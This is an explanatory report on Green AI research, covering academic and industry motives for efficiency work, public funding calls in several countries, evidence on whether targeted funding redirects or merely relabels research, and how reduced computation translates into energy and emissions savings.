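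For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) collected 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 conferences and journals across 32 subfields. Two of them labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, and the team then built word lists to detect those values in the rest. On a test set of about 310 sentences, the lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the value, where 1 means no errors.

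Jiang and colleagues found that abstracts on computer architecture and operating systems tended to emphasise efficiency and performance, while those on computer vision, a branch of AI, stressed performance, novelty and whether a method works on new data. So efficiency is an ordinary professional standard in the fields that design computers, and researchers can care about it without being short of GPUs or worried about the climate. But a word list can't show whether an author wants to save electricity or train a bigger model. Jiang and colleagues also left the link between values and funding to future work, and they didn't compare authors by how much hardware they had.

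### Companies want efficiency too

Companies have a simpler motive, which is to save money. *A Green(er) World for A.I* (2023) cites an older estimate that inference made up 90% of the infrastructure cost of machine learning in commercial use, and every saving on inference repeats with each request. A 1% cut in computing and infrastructure costs would save Anthropic almost $100 million in three months at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, a far larger incentive than any university lab has.

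Besiroglu and colleagues compared leading language papers from academia and industry. Engineering topics such as memory efficiency and splitting training across many chips appeared often in the industry papers and hardly at all in the academic ones.

Contests that score efficiency will not always help small labs, because a company can spend heavily on a search for an efficient model and then enter only that model. EfficientNet, an image model from Google, beat the best previous accuracy with 8.4 times fewer parameters, but Google's researchers had used an automated search to design its basic version. If a contest scores only the finished model's efficiency, the organisation that can afford the most experiments keeps its advantage. A small lab needs a contest that also counts the experiments run during development, the H in Schwartz and colleagues' cost equation.

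### Does the motive matter?

In their November 2025 review, Rojahn and Grum wrote that evidence on how academic reward systems, company targets and cultural norms discourage Green AI "remains sparse". They did not examine whether scarcity encourages it. Testing that would require following labs over time to see whether those with fewer GPUs move into efficiency research more often. The studies described here don't do that, so the comparative-advantage argument remains plausible, with some supporting testimony.

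Even if every academic who works on efficiency does so for lack of GPUs, that wouldn't mean their methods don't work. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a lab says its method halves the electricity needed to train a model, anyone with the code and a power meter can check, and the reading doesn't depend on why the lab chose the topic.

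Researchers' motives matter more when readers have to rely on experimental choices they can't see. A lab that needs an efficiency result might compare its method with a badly tuned rival, or leave failed experiments out of the compute it reports. Companies have interests too, because the belief that only enormous models matter favours whoever can afford them. These interests are reasons to check both sides' comparisons carefully, but they don't show who is right.

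A shortage of GPUs also gives a lab more reason to be right about its method's hardware needs than about its environmental benefits. A lab with only four GPUs will soon find out if its method needs more, but it loses nothing by being wrong about whether the method will reduce AI's total emissions, and it may never learn that it was wrong. Environmental claims therefore need more outside checking than hardware claims, especially once a funder is willing to pay for research that promises environmental benefits.

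## What funding is there for research described as green or sustainable AI?

Several governments pay for AI research that promises environmental benefits. Most programmes are worth between a few million and a few tens of millions of pounds or euros. Funders use "green", "frugal" and "sustainable" for different things: some want models that need less computation, some want better cooling for data centres, and some want AI for environmental uses, such as software that helps a town waste less water. A university lab that makes models more efficient can apply for only part of this money.

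### The British call

The closest match for such a lab is *Transformative sustainable AI technologies*, a 2026 call from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. It offers up to £10 million, subject to approval of the business case, for projects that start on 1 February 2027 and last up to 24 months. Applications closed on 10 November 2026.

A project can have a full economic cost of up to £602,500, including salaries, materials and overheads such as buildings and administration. UKRI pays 80% of this, up to £482,000, and the university pays the rest. At the maximum grant, £10 million would fund 20 projects, but UKRI also welcomes smaller applications, so the number could be higher.

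UKRI's examples of suitable topics are energy-efficient algorithms and software, smaller models built for one task, AI for settings with few resources, hardware and software designed together, efficient processors, and hardware that is easy to repair or take apart. A group that already builds small models would be working on a listed topic, but UKRI won't fund incremental work or the continuation of an existing project.

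UKRI defines sustainable AI broadly, to include the treatment of workers and communities, but it funds only technology projects, not those that are mainly social, environmental, legal, policy or ethical studies. It also excludes projects that focus on benchmarking existing tools and techniques against one another. It won't pay for doctoral studentships or any item of equipment costing more than £25,000. That limit rules out a server full of data-centre GPUs, but UKRI covers computing costs, so a team can rent GPUs instead.

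Applicants have to explain how their work would speed up the development of sustainable AI and how success would serve the government's industrial and AI strategies. They can promise environmental benefits without estimating how much energy the work would save. Precise forecasts would be unrealistic, because UKRI wants speculative research and accepts that many projects will fail.

The applicants review one another in a system called distributed peer review. Each team names one or two reviewers and receives about eight to ten rival proposals to score. Each proposal gets up to eight reviews, which UKRI uses to rank the proposals. There is no expert panel, and applicants can't reply to the reviews. A team that doesn't deliver its reviews on time loses its own application.

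Applicants who review proposals might be tempted to mark down their rivals. UKRI tries to prevent this by dividing reviewers and money into separate pools, so that teams score only proposals competing for another pool's money and can't improve their own ranking by being harsh. Shared assumptions are harder to remove, because every reviewer has also applied for sustainable AI funding, and probably few of them doubt that more efficient methods help the environment.

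### What one award buys

Suppose a team wins the maximum and spends a quarter of it, £120,500, on renting GPUs. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $157,000. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model, the Chinese company DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price the team can buy about 78,000 GPU-hours, enough to run four GPUs day and night for the full two years. Four is also the median number of GPUs that Hao and colleagues found in published papers.

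Excluding earlier research and experiments, DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3, about 36 times what the team could buy. Even if UKRI spent the entire £10 million on renting GPUs and nothing on staff, it would get about 6.5 million hours. That would cover a little over two training runs like V3's, but less than 3% of the 246 million hours that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. Rental prices change, but halving them would only double the hours that the same money buys.

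An award of this size therefore suits research on small models, or on large ones that someone else has trained. It can pay for a good test of a new training method at modest scale, but not at the scale where the largest companies would use the method.

### Austria's change of subject

FFG's *AI Ecosystems 2026* (2026), a guideline from the Austrian Research Promotion Agency, allocates up to €4.2 million to a topic named Green AI. The deadline was 6 October 2026. A project can receive between €100,000 and €1 million for up to three years, so the budget would pay for only four projects of the maximum size.

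Each consortium must include at least two companies, and the work has to count as industrial research. A university lab with an idea for a more efficient model therefore can't apply until it finds two companies that want to work on it.

The Austrian ministry behind the call used to fund environmental uses of AI through a programme line called "AI for Green". In 2026 it kept the name but switched the funding to making AI itself more sustainable. Spending totals under that name that include years from before and after the change will therefore combine the two.

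FFG's suggested topics include pruning, which removes parameters that a model hardly needs, and knowledge distillation, which usually means training a small model to imitate a large one. They also include quantisation, which stores each number less precisely. A billion parameters take up four gigabytes at 32 bits each, and one gigabyte at eight. FFG would also pay for tools that measure the environmental footprint of AI, whereas UKRI doesn't want projects that mainly assess sustainability. Neither funder is interested in routine work, and FFG excludes projects that merely adapt an existing model to a new use.

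In its guideline, FFG lists four potential benefits of energy-efficient AI, in this order: lower operating costs, which make companies more competitive; the ability to run AI on small devices; a smaller ecological footprint; and compliance with regulations. FFG also describes low energy use as a direct condition of competitiveness, because energy is expensive in Europe. Like Schwartz, FFG thinks that inference uses far more energy than training, but several of its topics, such as smaller training sets, mainly reduce the energy used in training.

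### The European Union

The largest open call is for data centres. *Energy efficiency and sustainability of AI data processing in Data Centres (IA)*, from Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU research money, lists a budget of €39 million and four expected grants of €9–10 million each. The call opened on 17 November 2026 and closes on 18 March 2027.

The EU funding call covers better cooling for AI chips, backup batteries that need little cooling, uses for waste heat, and software that schedules computing jobs for times when electricity is cleaner. Most of this would save energy or carbon without reducing the computation behind a result. For example, if a data centre uses 100 units of electricity for its chips and 40 for cooling, halving the electricity used for cooling cuts the total from 140 to 120, but every model still needs as many FLOPs as before. The call also mentions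 optimising AI models, but only as one part of running the whole site efficiently.

Projects must start with technology that already works in a realistic setting and finish with something close to a product. Large companies and research institutes are better equipped for this than small university groups.

The EU's stated aims include "strategic autonomy" as well as its climate goals, so the rules exclude organisations in eligible countries if China, or an entity based there, controls them. The funder can also object to a transfer or exclusive licence of the results for up to four years after a project ends, according to *Energy efficiency and sustainability of AI data processing in Data Centres (IA)* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. A related call for spreading AI processing over many sites has the same closing date. VistaGare's *New approaches for decentralized, federated and sustainable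 AI data processing (RIA)* (2026) gives the reason for that call, which is that centralised sites are running into limits on energy and computing capacity.

Individual researchers have a better chance with ENFIELD, an EU-funded network whose four themes are green, adaptive, human-centric and trustworthy AI. CORDIS lists 30 consortium members from 18 countries. The network set aside €1.1 million for 76 research visits across all four themes (IMT, *ENFIELD project*). Each visitor gets €2,400 a month for up to six months (INOVA+, *ENFIELD project with open applications to support research in Artificial Intelligence*), which is enough to cover the stay but not much computing.

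Some of ENFIELD's green topics are about how beneficial efficiency is. Systematic Paris-Region's *ENFIELD 4th Exchange Scheme Open Call* lists rebound effects and the question of how green physics-informed machine learning really is. The grants are small, but they fund the kind of checking that the UKRI call leaves out.

ENFIELD also gives up to €60,000 to small applied projects in energy, healthcare, manufacturing and space. INOVA+'s *ENFIELD launches the 2nd Innovation Schemes Open Call* reports more than 120 applications in the first round and about ten expected winners in the second. ENFIELD planned 18 such projects in total, which would leave about eight for the first round, or perhaps one in fifteen applicants. ELIAS, a European network with "sustainability" in its name, offered grants of the same size, but C2D3's *ELIAS Launches 1st Open Call* says they were for AI that tackles problems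 such as climate change, which is AI for green.

### France and Germany

French funders prefer the word "frugal". In March 2024, three national research bodies launched an AI research programme worth €73 million over six years, with nine projects and more than 50 research teams. CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024) describes three themes: frugal and embedded AI, trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematics of AI. Embedded AI runs inside devices such as cars and machines. CEA, one of the three bodies, doesn't say how much each theme gets, so funding for frugal AI is at most €73 million and probably much less.

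France also has a five-year, €40 million fund for "frugal AI" that helps local authorities with the ecological transition. Banque des Territoires' *Démonstrateurs d'IA frugale au service de la transition écologique dans les territoires* (2023) requires each applicant to show both that the system is frugal (Green AI) and that its use would benefit the environment (AI for green). Applicants have to justify using AI where a simpler digital method might do. They must also estimate the system's energy consumption with Green Algorithms, a free online calculator, and state where the servers are. These demands are much more exact than UKRI's, though they are also easier to meet for a system that is nearly ready to use.

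Local authorities and their partners were slow to take up the money. The fund opened in July 2022 with three rounds planned. More than €30 million of the €40 million was still available in the second round, according to *Présentation des modalités pratiques de l’appel à projets*, a presentation by Chaffotte, an official of the bank that runs the fund.

Germany's environment ministry (BMU) has paid for both Green AI and AI for green since at least 2021. Its *KI-Leuchttürme für Umwelt, Klima, Natur und Ressourcen* (2021), or "AI lighthouses" for the environment, has one strand for AI that protects the climate and another for resource-efficient AI. The ministry justifies the second strand much as critics of Red AI do, arguing that energy use keeps rising while performance gains shrink. The techniques it names include pruning, distillation and quantisation.

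The ministry also required applicants to describe their projects' negative effects, including rebound effects, and possible countermeasures, and to make a plausible case that the environmental benefits would clearly outweigh the harms. UKRI and FFG have no comparable requirement. Such a case is only a forecast, and the applicant has an interest in making it favorable, but to make it they have to consider how people will use a more efficient method.

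The first two rounds supported 53 projects with about €70 million, according to Silicon Saxony, an industry association. That averages about €1.3 million per project, but the total covers both kinds of project. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, gives a larger figure of €150 million for the ministry's spending, which also combines sustainable AI and AI for the environment. One pilot project at the ministry's "Green-AI Hub" predicts how much material a company should order, and aims to save about ten tonnes of metal and plastic a year. This project is AI for green, despite the hub's name. A later call worth about €24 million, BMUV's *Förderaufruf „KI-Leuchttürme für den Natürlichen Klimaschutz“ im Rahmen des ANK*, is also for AI for green.

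Germany's research ministry funds efficiency research for different reasons. BMFTR's *Leistungsfähige und energieeffiziente KI-Prozessorsysteme (Kolibri)* (2026) funds fast, energy-efficient AI processors, mainly for cars, factories, robots, medical devices and defence. Universities can recover all their eligible costs, plus a further 20%, but they must work with industry. Each project must build a working demonstrator and measure its speed and energy efficiency on a relevant benchmark. Participants can use the results only in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

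### The United States

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited research on the environmental effects of computing through *Design for Environmental Sustainability in Computing (DESC)* (2022), with deadlines in 2023, 2024 and 2025. NSF has since archived the programme. In a presentation for applicants, NSF ruled out projects that were purely about performance or energy efficiency, and projects that used computing to make other sectors more sustainable. These rules would have excluded much of the research that Austria wants.

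Applicants had to measure an environmental improvement beyond energy efficiency, for example in how computers are made, reused or thrown away. Halving the electricity needed to train a model would not have qualified on its own. This was the narrowest of the programmes, and the hardest to enter by relabelling an ordinary efficiency project as sustainable. NSF also included sustainable computing in a $36 million round of large awards in 2024. According to NSF, one of these went to Carbon Connect, a five-year project led by Harvard University to reduce the environmental impact of computer systems.

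American universities also give seed grants for early work. The Scott Institute for Energy Innovation's *From GPU efficiency research to ultra-fast AI inference startup* (2026) describes one that Carnegie Mellon's energy institute gave to the computer scientist Dimitrios Skarlatos in 2025. The grant led to two papers on GPU efficiency, and Skarlatos said one of the methods cuts the energy used by coding agents and similar systems by almost 30%. In 2026 he co-founded a company to sell faster inference. UC Santa Barbara's energy-efficiency institute announced seed grants for five projects in October 2026, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *UCSB’s IEE invests in 5 AI, computing related projects* (2026).

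### Climate, cost and security

Only NSF's programme relied almost entirely on environmental reasons, though the German environment ministry's came close. The other funders combine climate with economic reasons and national interest. UKRI mentions the climate crisis, but also says that using fewer resources would "enable sovereign AI for less cost" and hopes for benefits to national security. Austria wants technological sovereignty as well as lower bills. CEA's announcement focuses on sovereignty and European leadership and mentions the environment only briefly. The German research ministry begins with the rising energy use of data centres, but its goals are better chips for German industry and more expertise in designing them.

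These reasons require different results. If each answer costs less but people ask for many more answers, a funder that wants cheaper AI has succeeded, but one that wants lower emissions may not have. Skarlatos explained that the energy savings let an operator install more hardware within the same power budget or run more work on existing hardware. That is a sensible goal where electricity is scarce, but it means getting more work out of the same electricity, which would leave the power bill unchanged.

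### How large is the incentive?

Funders that offer green AI alongside other subjects don't favour it. UKRI's parallel call for explainable AI, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, offers up to £10 million over two years, the same as its sustainable AI call. FFG gives Green AI the same €4.2 million as hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with logical rules. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* offers up to £32 million over six years for one general AI lab, more than three times the total for the sustainable AI call.

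These amounts are also small shares of the larger programmes. The EU's €39 million for data centres is just under 6% of the €678.3 million that Ideal-ist lists for digital topics in the relevant part of the EU research programme for 2026 and 2027. France 2030, the French state's investment plan, has put €3.3 billion into AI. The €40 million fund and the €73 million research programme together equal 3.4% of that, even if all the research is counted as frugal.

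However, national funding shares are a poor guide to what attracts an individual researcher. A professor whose staff contracts are running out cares about the size of one award and the chance of winning it. An award of £482,000 can keep a small group going for two years, and that group has little reason to care that the government spends far more on AI elsewhere. The incentive is therefore weak across the field but can be strong for a lab that already works on something close to efficiency.

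Such a lab can also look for funding that isn't labelled green. Greentech Innovation's list of French AI funding calls includes €155 million for embedded AI, almost four times the fund for frugal AI in local government. Models that run inside a car or a machine have to be small and use little power, so many of the same techniques apply. The lab can justify that work to an industrial funder without mentioning the climate.

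## Does green funding change the research or only its description?

A green AI call can send money to labs that already work on efficiency (selection), persuade other labs to take it up (redirection), or lead researchers to describe unchanged work as green (relabelling). The number of green projects rises in all three cases, so that number alone doesn't show whether any research changed. Proposals, papers and careers would show different patterns:

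| Effect | Proposals | Papers | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Applicants have already published on the topic | Topics and methods stay the same, though there may be more papers | Winners' groups grow, and few people switch topics |
| Redirection | Applicants come from other topics | Methods, references and co-authors change after the award | Researchers move for good, or go back when the money ends |
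| Relabelling | Environmental terms appear in proposals for familiar work | Titles and introductions change, but methods don't | Topics stay the same while the vocabulary follows the funder |

Changes to the research and to its description often occur together. A group that has compressed models for years might mention carbon for the first time in a green grant application, win the grant, and then hire someone to make its first measurements of electricity use.

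Selection can also change a field without changing anyone's topic. Suppose ten labs each publish four papers a year on compression, and a funding call pays for one extra researcher at each lab, who writes one more a year. The field now gets 50 compression papers a year instead of 40. But if the labs would have hired those researchers with other money, the call has changed only the source of their funding.

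### What it costs to move a scientist

The best measurements of how funding redirects research come from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited applications on topics it had chosen. The data cover 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2–3 million each. Myers estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on the money available and on how closely the call matched their earlier work.

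How closely a funding call matched a researcher's existing work mattered far more than the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The calls therefore mainly drew people who were already working on almost the same thing.

A working-paper version estimated that redirecting a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That implies original funding of about $333,000 a year. UKRI's largest sustainable AI award is £241,000 a year, or about $313,000 at $1.30 to the pound. If the same cost applied to machine learning, the award would fall far short of the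 extra $1 million needed for even that small change.

Changing topic probably costs less in machine learning than in biology. A biologist may need new instruments, animals and permits, whereas someone who trains image classifiers can start pruning them with the same GPUs and data and much of the same code. A move into chip design would cost far more. Nobody seems to have measured these costs, so Myers's dollar figure is a poor guide for machine learning, but the finding that funding calls attract people who already work close to the topic probably still applies.

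Selection may even be desirable for a funder. Myers estimated that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites several studies in which targeted funding temporarily moved researchers out of familiar areas, and its own results suggest that such moves could produce less influential work.

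*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares funded projects with their resulting publications in European Union and NIH programmes. It found that funders' strategies clearly changed which projects won money but had a more moderate effect on the publications. Researchers may have relabelled their work, or they may have sincerely meant to change direction and found it harder than they expected. The study does point to structural constraints on how health research is done, which would be consistent with the second explanation.

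### How researchers adapt to funders

Surveys of grant applications show little about what researchers do once they have the money, so some sociologists have asked them. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at German and Australian universities, where shrinking budgets had made them more dependent on outside grants. *The 'Quality Myth'* (Laudel, 2006), a companion paper that probably draws on the same interviews, reports a sample of 45 physicists in Germany and 21 in Australia.

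The physicists' strategies differed between the two countries, and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting to funding changed the content of their research, including its quality and how innovative it was, as well as the wording of their proposals. Laudel thinks the findings apply to other resource-intensive fields that have moved from stable to external funding. Machine learning partly fits, but a lab with few GPUs can shrink its experiment or borrow a released model, whereas a physicist can't do the experiment at all without a working laser. Interviews also depend on what people remember and admit, and a scientist who changed topic for money may prefer to give a scientific reason.

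In *Governing Science*, a review of research on how science policy affects what scientists study, Gläser and Laudel (2016) conclude that window dressing plays an important role in winning grants but that funders' priorities also change research. They have little doubt that targeted funding increases work on the intended topics, though they found far less evidence about how the topics change. Peer review tends to favour proposals linked to an applicant's existing expertise. Some researchers get round this by using an existing grant to start something new, and the research then changes while its official description stays the same.

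The review also describes Leydesdorff and Gauthier's 1996 comparison of national priority programmes in the Netherlands and Canada. Dutch scientists used the money to expand the priority fields, while Canadian scientists used it to continue their existing work. Leydesdorff and Gauthier attributed the difference partly to the spare, unrestricted funding Dutch researchers still had, which let them add new work without giving up the old. If the same holds in machine learning, labs with little other funding need green grants most but are the least able to use them to change direction.

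A lack of spare money can also have the opposite effect. By 2014 the Dutch system had no spare money left, and another study in the review found that national priorities could make other fields disappear. Green AI money is too small a share of AI funding to make a whole subfield disappear.

Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, studied exaggeration in grant applications. They asked 50 academics in Britain and Australia about the statements that set out a project's expected benefits outside academia. In *Impact sensationalism* (2016), a summary for a research blog, they report that interviewees called these statements "virtually meaningless" and "made up stories". One British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies."

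An Australian lecturer, however, described the practice as being imaginative rather than lying, and the interviewees disagreed about whether the statements influenced funding decisions at all. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could recognise implausible claims. British applicants could also explain why their work had no route to impact, although some evidently didn't trust that option.

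Fifty interviews can show that academics embellish and how they justify it, but not how often they do it. The pressure to embellish was also strongest in theoretical subjects, where the practical benefit is hard to see. A researcher who halves the computation a model needs has a real benefit to describe, and the temptation is to exaggerate it, for example by assuming that every company will adopt the method and that nobody will use the saved computation to run more models. Byrne's reviewers would find exaggeration harder to catch than fiction, particularly where a funder doesn't ask for an estimate of the energy saved.

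### Techniques older than the label

Austria's Green AI call shows how existing work can qualify without changing. FFG lists eight groups of suitable topics, and at least five of the techniques in them are older than the term "Green AI", which dates from 2019.

Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla described a pruning method in 1989 under the name Optimal Brain Damage. They estimated how much a network's error would rise if they deleted a parameter:

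s = ½ · h · w²

Here w is the value of the parameter and h measures how sharply the error curves as that parameter changes. A parameter of 0.1 with h = 2 gets a score of 0.01. A parameter of 1 with h = 0.004 gets only 0.002, so it is safer to delete even though it is ten times larger. LeCun and colleagues hoped for better results on new data, a need for fewer training examples, and more speed. They didn't list any environmental benefit.

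Researchers were already testing quantisation in the early 1990s. In 2015 Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally combined it with pruning in a method called Deep Compression, which shrank AlexNet from 240 megabytes to 6.9 without loss of accuracy. They wanted large networks to fit on phones, but they also measured the energy saved.

Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published an early version of knowledge distillation in 2006, intended for devices such as hand-held organisers and hearing aids. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the name "distillation" in 2015.

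Edge AI runs a model on or near the device that collects the data, so the data does not have to be sent to a data centre. Google released MobileNets, a family of image models for phones, in 2017. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, often by computing only when a signal arrives. Carver Mead described the idea in a 1990 article, and low power consumption was one of its attractions from the start.

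A lab that worked on any of these techniques in 2018 could therefore propose the same topic to FFG in 2026. FFG asked for these techniques because they can save energy, and they could do so before anyone called them green, so the overlap is not evidence of bad faith. The research can still be new, since applicants must advance the state of the art, and compressing a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters to four bits per number raises problems that nobody had in 1991.

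Growth in Green AI is hard to interpret because some of it may come from new descriptions of existing techniques. Rojahn and Grum count pruning, quantisation and distillation among the methods of Green AI, and their collection contains 6 articles from 2019 and 24 from 2024. A researcher who wrote about "model compression" in 2018 and measured its carbon savings in 2024 would add to the 2024 count without having changed techniques.

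### Climate terms in American proposals

US federal priorities have turned against climate research since January 2025, which gives researchers a reason to remove green language. Grist, an environmental news outlet, counted 889 NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in their titles or abstracts in 2023, and 148 in 2025. That is a fall of 83%, though Grist reports 77%. NSF staff approved fewer climate grants, which explains some of the fall. Mentions of "extreme weather" rose, which suggests that rewording explains some of it too.

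Scientists told Grist that they were rewording their proposals. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, now writes about "weather extremes", and said that proposals obviously about climate change get through if they avoid the phrase "climate change". A memo at the Department of Agriculture's research service listed more than 100 terms for staff to avoid in agreements and contracts, about a third of them related to climate. Ethan Roberts, a union president there, described presenting a study as one about a crop disease, with the weather as background.

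An anonymous scientist at the same service described relabelling in the other direction. The scientist said the service had labelled a project on soil-free plant growing as climate research only to "satisfy the previous Biden administration", and the new administration then cut it along with the real climate projects.

A study of NIH grants comes closer to isolating relabelling, because it compared descriptions of the same projects. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* reports that researchers compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants. Words from lists of politically sensitive terms disappeared at ten times the rate of ordinary control words. The lists included "climate change", but most of the terms concerned diversity and health, and the study didn't separate the topics. Some projects may have changed along with their abstracts.

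Some of these edits were compulsory. According to *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026), NIH guidance from March 2025 required removing language about diversity, equity and inclusion even from awards that did not support such activities. Edits ordered by a funder are weak evidence of what the researchers would have written themselves.

Researchers may also respond by changing more than their wording. *Science under Threat* (2026) examined economics papers for 197 flagged terms and, among the papers that used them most, found signs of change in the full text as well as the abstracts. Papers that acknowledged no federal funding seemed to change too, which points to self-censorship. However, most of the full-text estimates are imprecise, and economics working papers differ greatly from machine-learning grants.

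Researchers reported similar pressure during Trump's first term. In 2017, they said the Department of Energy had asked them to reword proposals to avoid "climate change" and "global warming" (Offord, *Researchers Advised to Remove Climate Change Language*).

### Has efficiency research changed its justification?

Arguments about energy supply, competitiveness and security now appear in American grants for efficient computing, but it is unclear whether they have replaced environmental ones. In 2024 an NSF official praised winning projects for opening paths in "computational decarbonization". An August 2025 NSF award of $375,213 pays for a workshop that brings researchers together with companies that build AI models. The award's abstract says that energy will soon limit progress in AI, and it justifies work on more efficient models on the grounds of US technological leadership, "economic vitality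 and U.S. national defense". The abstract doesn't mention climate or carbon.

Other awards from the same summer are harder to interpret. NSF's DESC programme for sustainable computing gave Boston University $600,000 for data centres that adjust their electricity use to the needs of the grid. The abstract opens with the growth of AI and grid stability, and mentions carbon only as one of the constraints. The programme's previous deadline was in September 2024, before the presidential election, so the emphasis on the grid may well predate any political pressure.

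A grant with "sustainable" in its title, under NSF's CRII scheme, funds work on compressed models, including quantised ones. Its abstract gives cost and the chance to run models on laptops and phones as reasons for the work, not climate. NSF did not remove green terms from every award, since its CAREER award to a University of Kentucky researcher, which began in July 2025, kept both "sustainable" and "carbon-efficient" in its title.

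These few abstracts show which arguments were acceptable in 2025. Proving that anyone recast a project would require an earlier version of the same proposal, as in the NIH study, but no earlier versions of these four are public. Arguments from competitiveness aren't unique to the new administration, since European funders also use them alongside climate in their green AI calls.

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications and has $293 million to spend, according to *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science 'Genesis Mission' Awards Funding to 5 UT* (Irving, 2026). Its stated aims include "energy dominance" and national security. The five projects involving the University of Texas at Austin apply AI to subjects such as proteins, metals and nuclear reactors, and none is meant to make AI itself more efficient. If the other projects are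 similar, an efficiency lab would have to change its research, not only how it describes that research, to get this money.

### The missing study

No published study appears to isolate the effect of green funding calls on machine-learning research. Researchers could compare labs that narrowly won a green grant with labs that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. They would need each lab's earlier papers, its proposal, and its papers and code for several years afterwards. If both groups went on to publish the same kind of work, the grant would have changed the research little. If the winners' proposals also described their usual methods in newly environmental terms, that would suggest relabelling.

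Sample size would be a problem for a study of this question. UKRI's call may fund only about 20 projects, and none has started yet. Germany's environment ministry has funded more than 50, some of them long enough ago to have produced results, but many of those apply AI to environmental problems rather than making AI itself more efficient. A study would probably have to combine projects from several countries' calls, and funders would have to release the proposals they rejected.

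So far, the case rests on evidence from other fields, which suggests that green funding calls mostly support labs already close to the topic, that some of those labs change how they describe their work, and that fewer change direction. Changes of direction could be more common in machine learning, mainly because researchers there can switch techniques with little effort.

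## Do more efficient methods save energy in practice?

More efficient methods usually save energy, but often much less than their FLOP counts suggest. Fewer FLOPs reduce emissions only if the method runs for less time, the shorter run uses less electricity, and generating that electricity releases carbon. Researchers can check each of these conditions, but many papers report only the FLOPs.

### From FLOPs to emissions

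Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give a formula that any lab can use:

Energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × PUE

Emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the electricity used by the computing equipment.

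Eight GPUs that each draw 0.5 kilowatts for 100 hours use 400 kilowatt-hours, or 480 with a 20% overhead. Those 480 kilowatt-hours produce 192 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and 24 kilograms on a grid that emits 0.05.

Suppose a new method halves the job's FLOPs but cuts its running time by only a fifth, to 80 hours. The job then uses 384 kilowatt-hours and emits 154 kilograms of carbon dioxide on the dirtier grid. A paper could accurately report 50% less computation, although the method saves only 20% of the electricity. Moving the original job to the cleaner grid would have avoided more than four times as much carbon as the new method does.

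Something similar happened with the Evolved Transformer, a language model design that Google found by automated search. Patterson and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Transformer of similar accuracy on two kinds of chip:

| Chip | FLOPs | Training time | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 GPU | −36% | −9% | −16% |
| Google TPU v2 | −36% | −23% | −25% |

The new design needed less arithmetic, but the chips did that arithmetic more slowly. On the GPUs, speed fell from 6.7 to 4.7 trillion operations a second. Electricity use fell more than running time did because the GPUs also drew a little less power.

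On the same hardware, running time is a better guide to electricity use than FLOPs are. Patterson and colleagues found that average power varied little between models on the same type of chip, with a standard deviation of 2–11%. But a job that finishes in half the time on twice as many chips saves no electricity.

They also calculated the emissions from Google's training of the Evolved Transformer on TPUs in its Iowa data centre, and compared them with those from training the older model on GPUs in an average American data centre. Emissions fell 57-fold, from 136 kilograms to 2.4. The new model contributed least, a factor of about 1.2, against 1.4 for the more efficient building, 5.4 for cleaner electricity and 6.2 for the chips. The electricity factor depends on Google's accounting, which subtracts the clean energy that the company bought on the same grid in the same hours. The Iowa grid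 itself was slightly dirtier than the American average, and without that subtraction emissions fell by a factor of 9.5.

The formula also leaves out hardware manufacturing. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues estimated that the electricity used directly to train BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, produced 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The total rose to 50.5 tonnes when they included making the equipment and keeping it switched on between jobs.

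### Why fewer FLOPs may not save time

Chips spend much of their time and energy fetching numbers from memory. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) puts the energy needed to read a number from external memory at 640 picojoules, 128 times as much as from memory on the chip and about a thousand times as much as simple arithmetic. Those figures describe an old generation of chips, but they show how a method can remove a lot of arithmetic without saving much energy. *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports that giving AlexNet fewer categories to recognise greatly reduced its number of parameters but had little effect on its energy use. A pruning method designed to save energy cut consumption by a factor of 3.7 on AlexNet, but only 1.6 on GoogLeNet, a more compact network.

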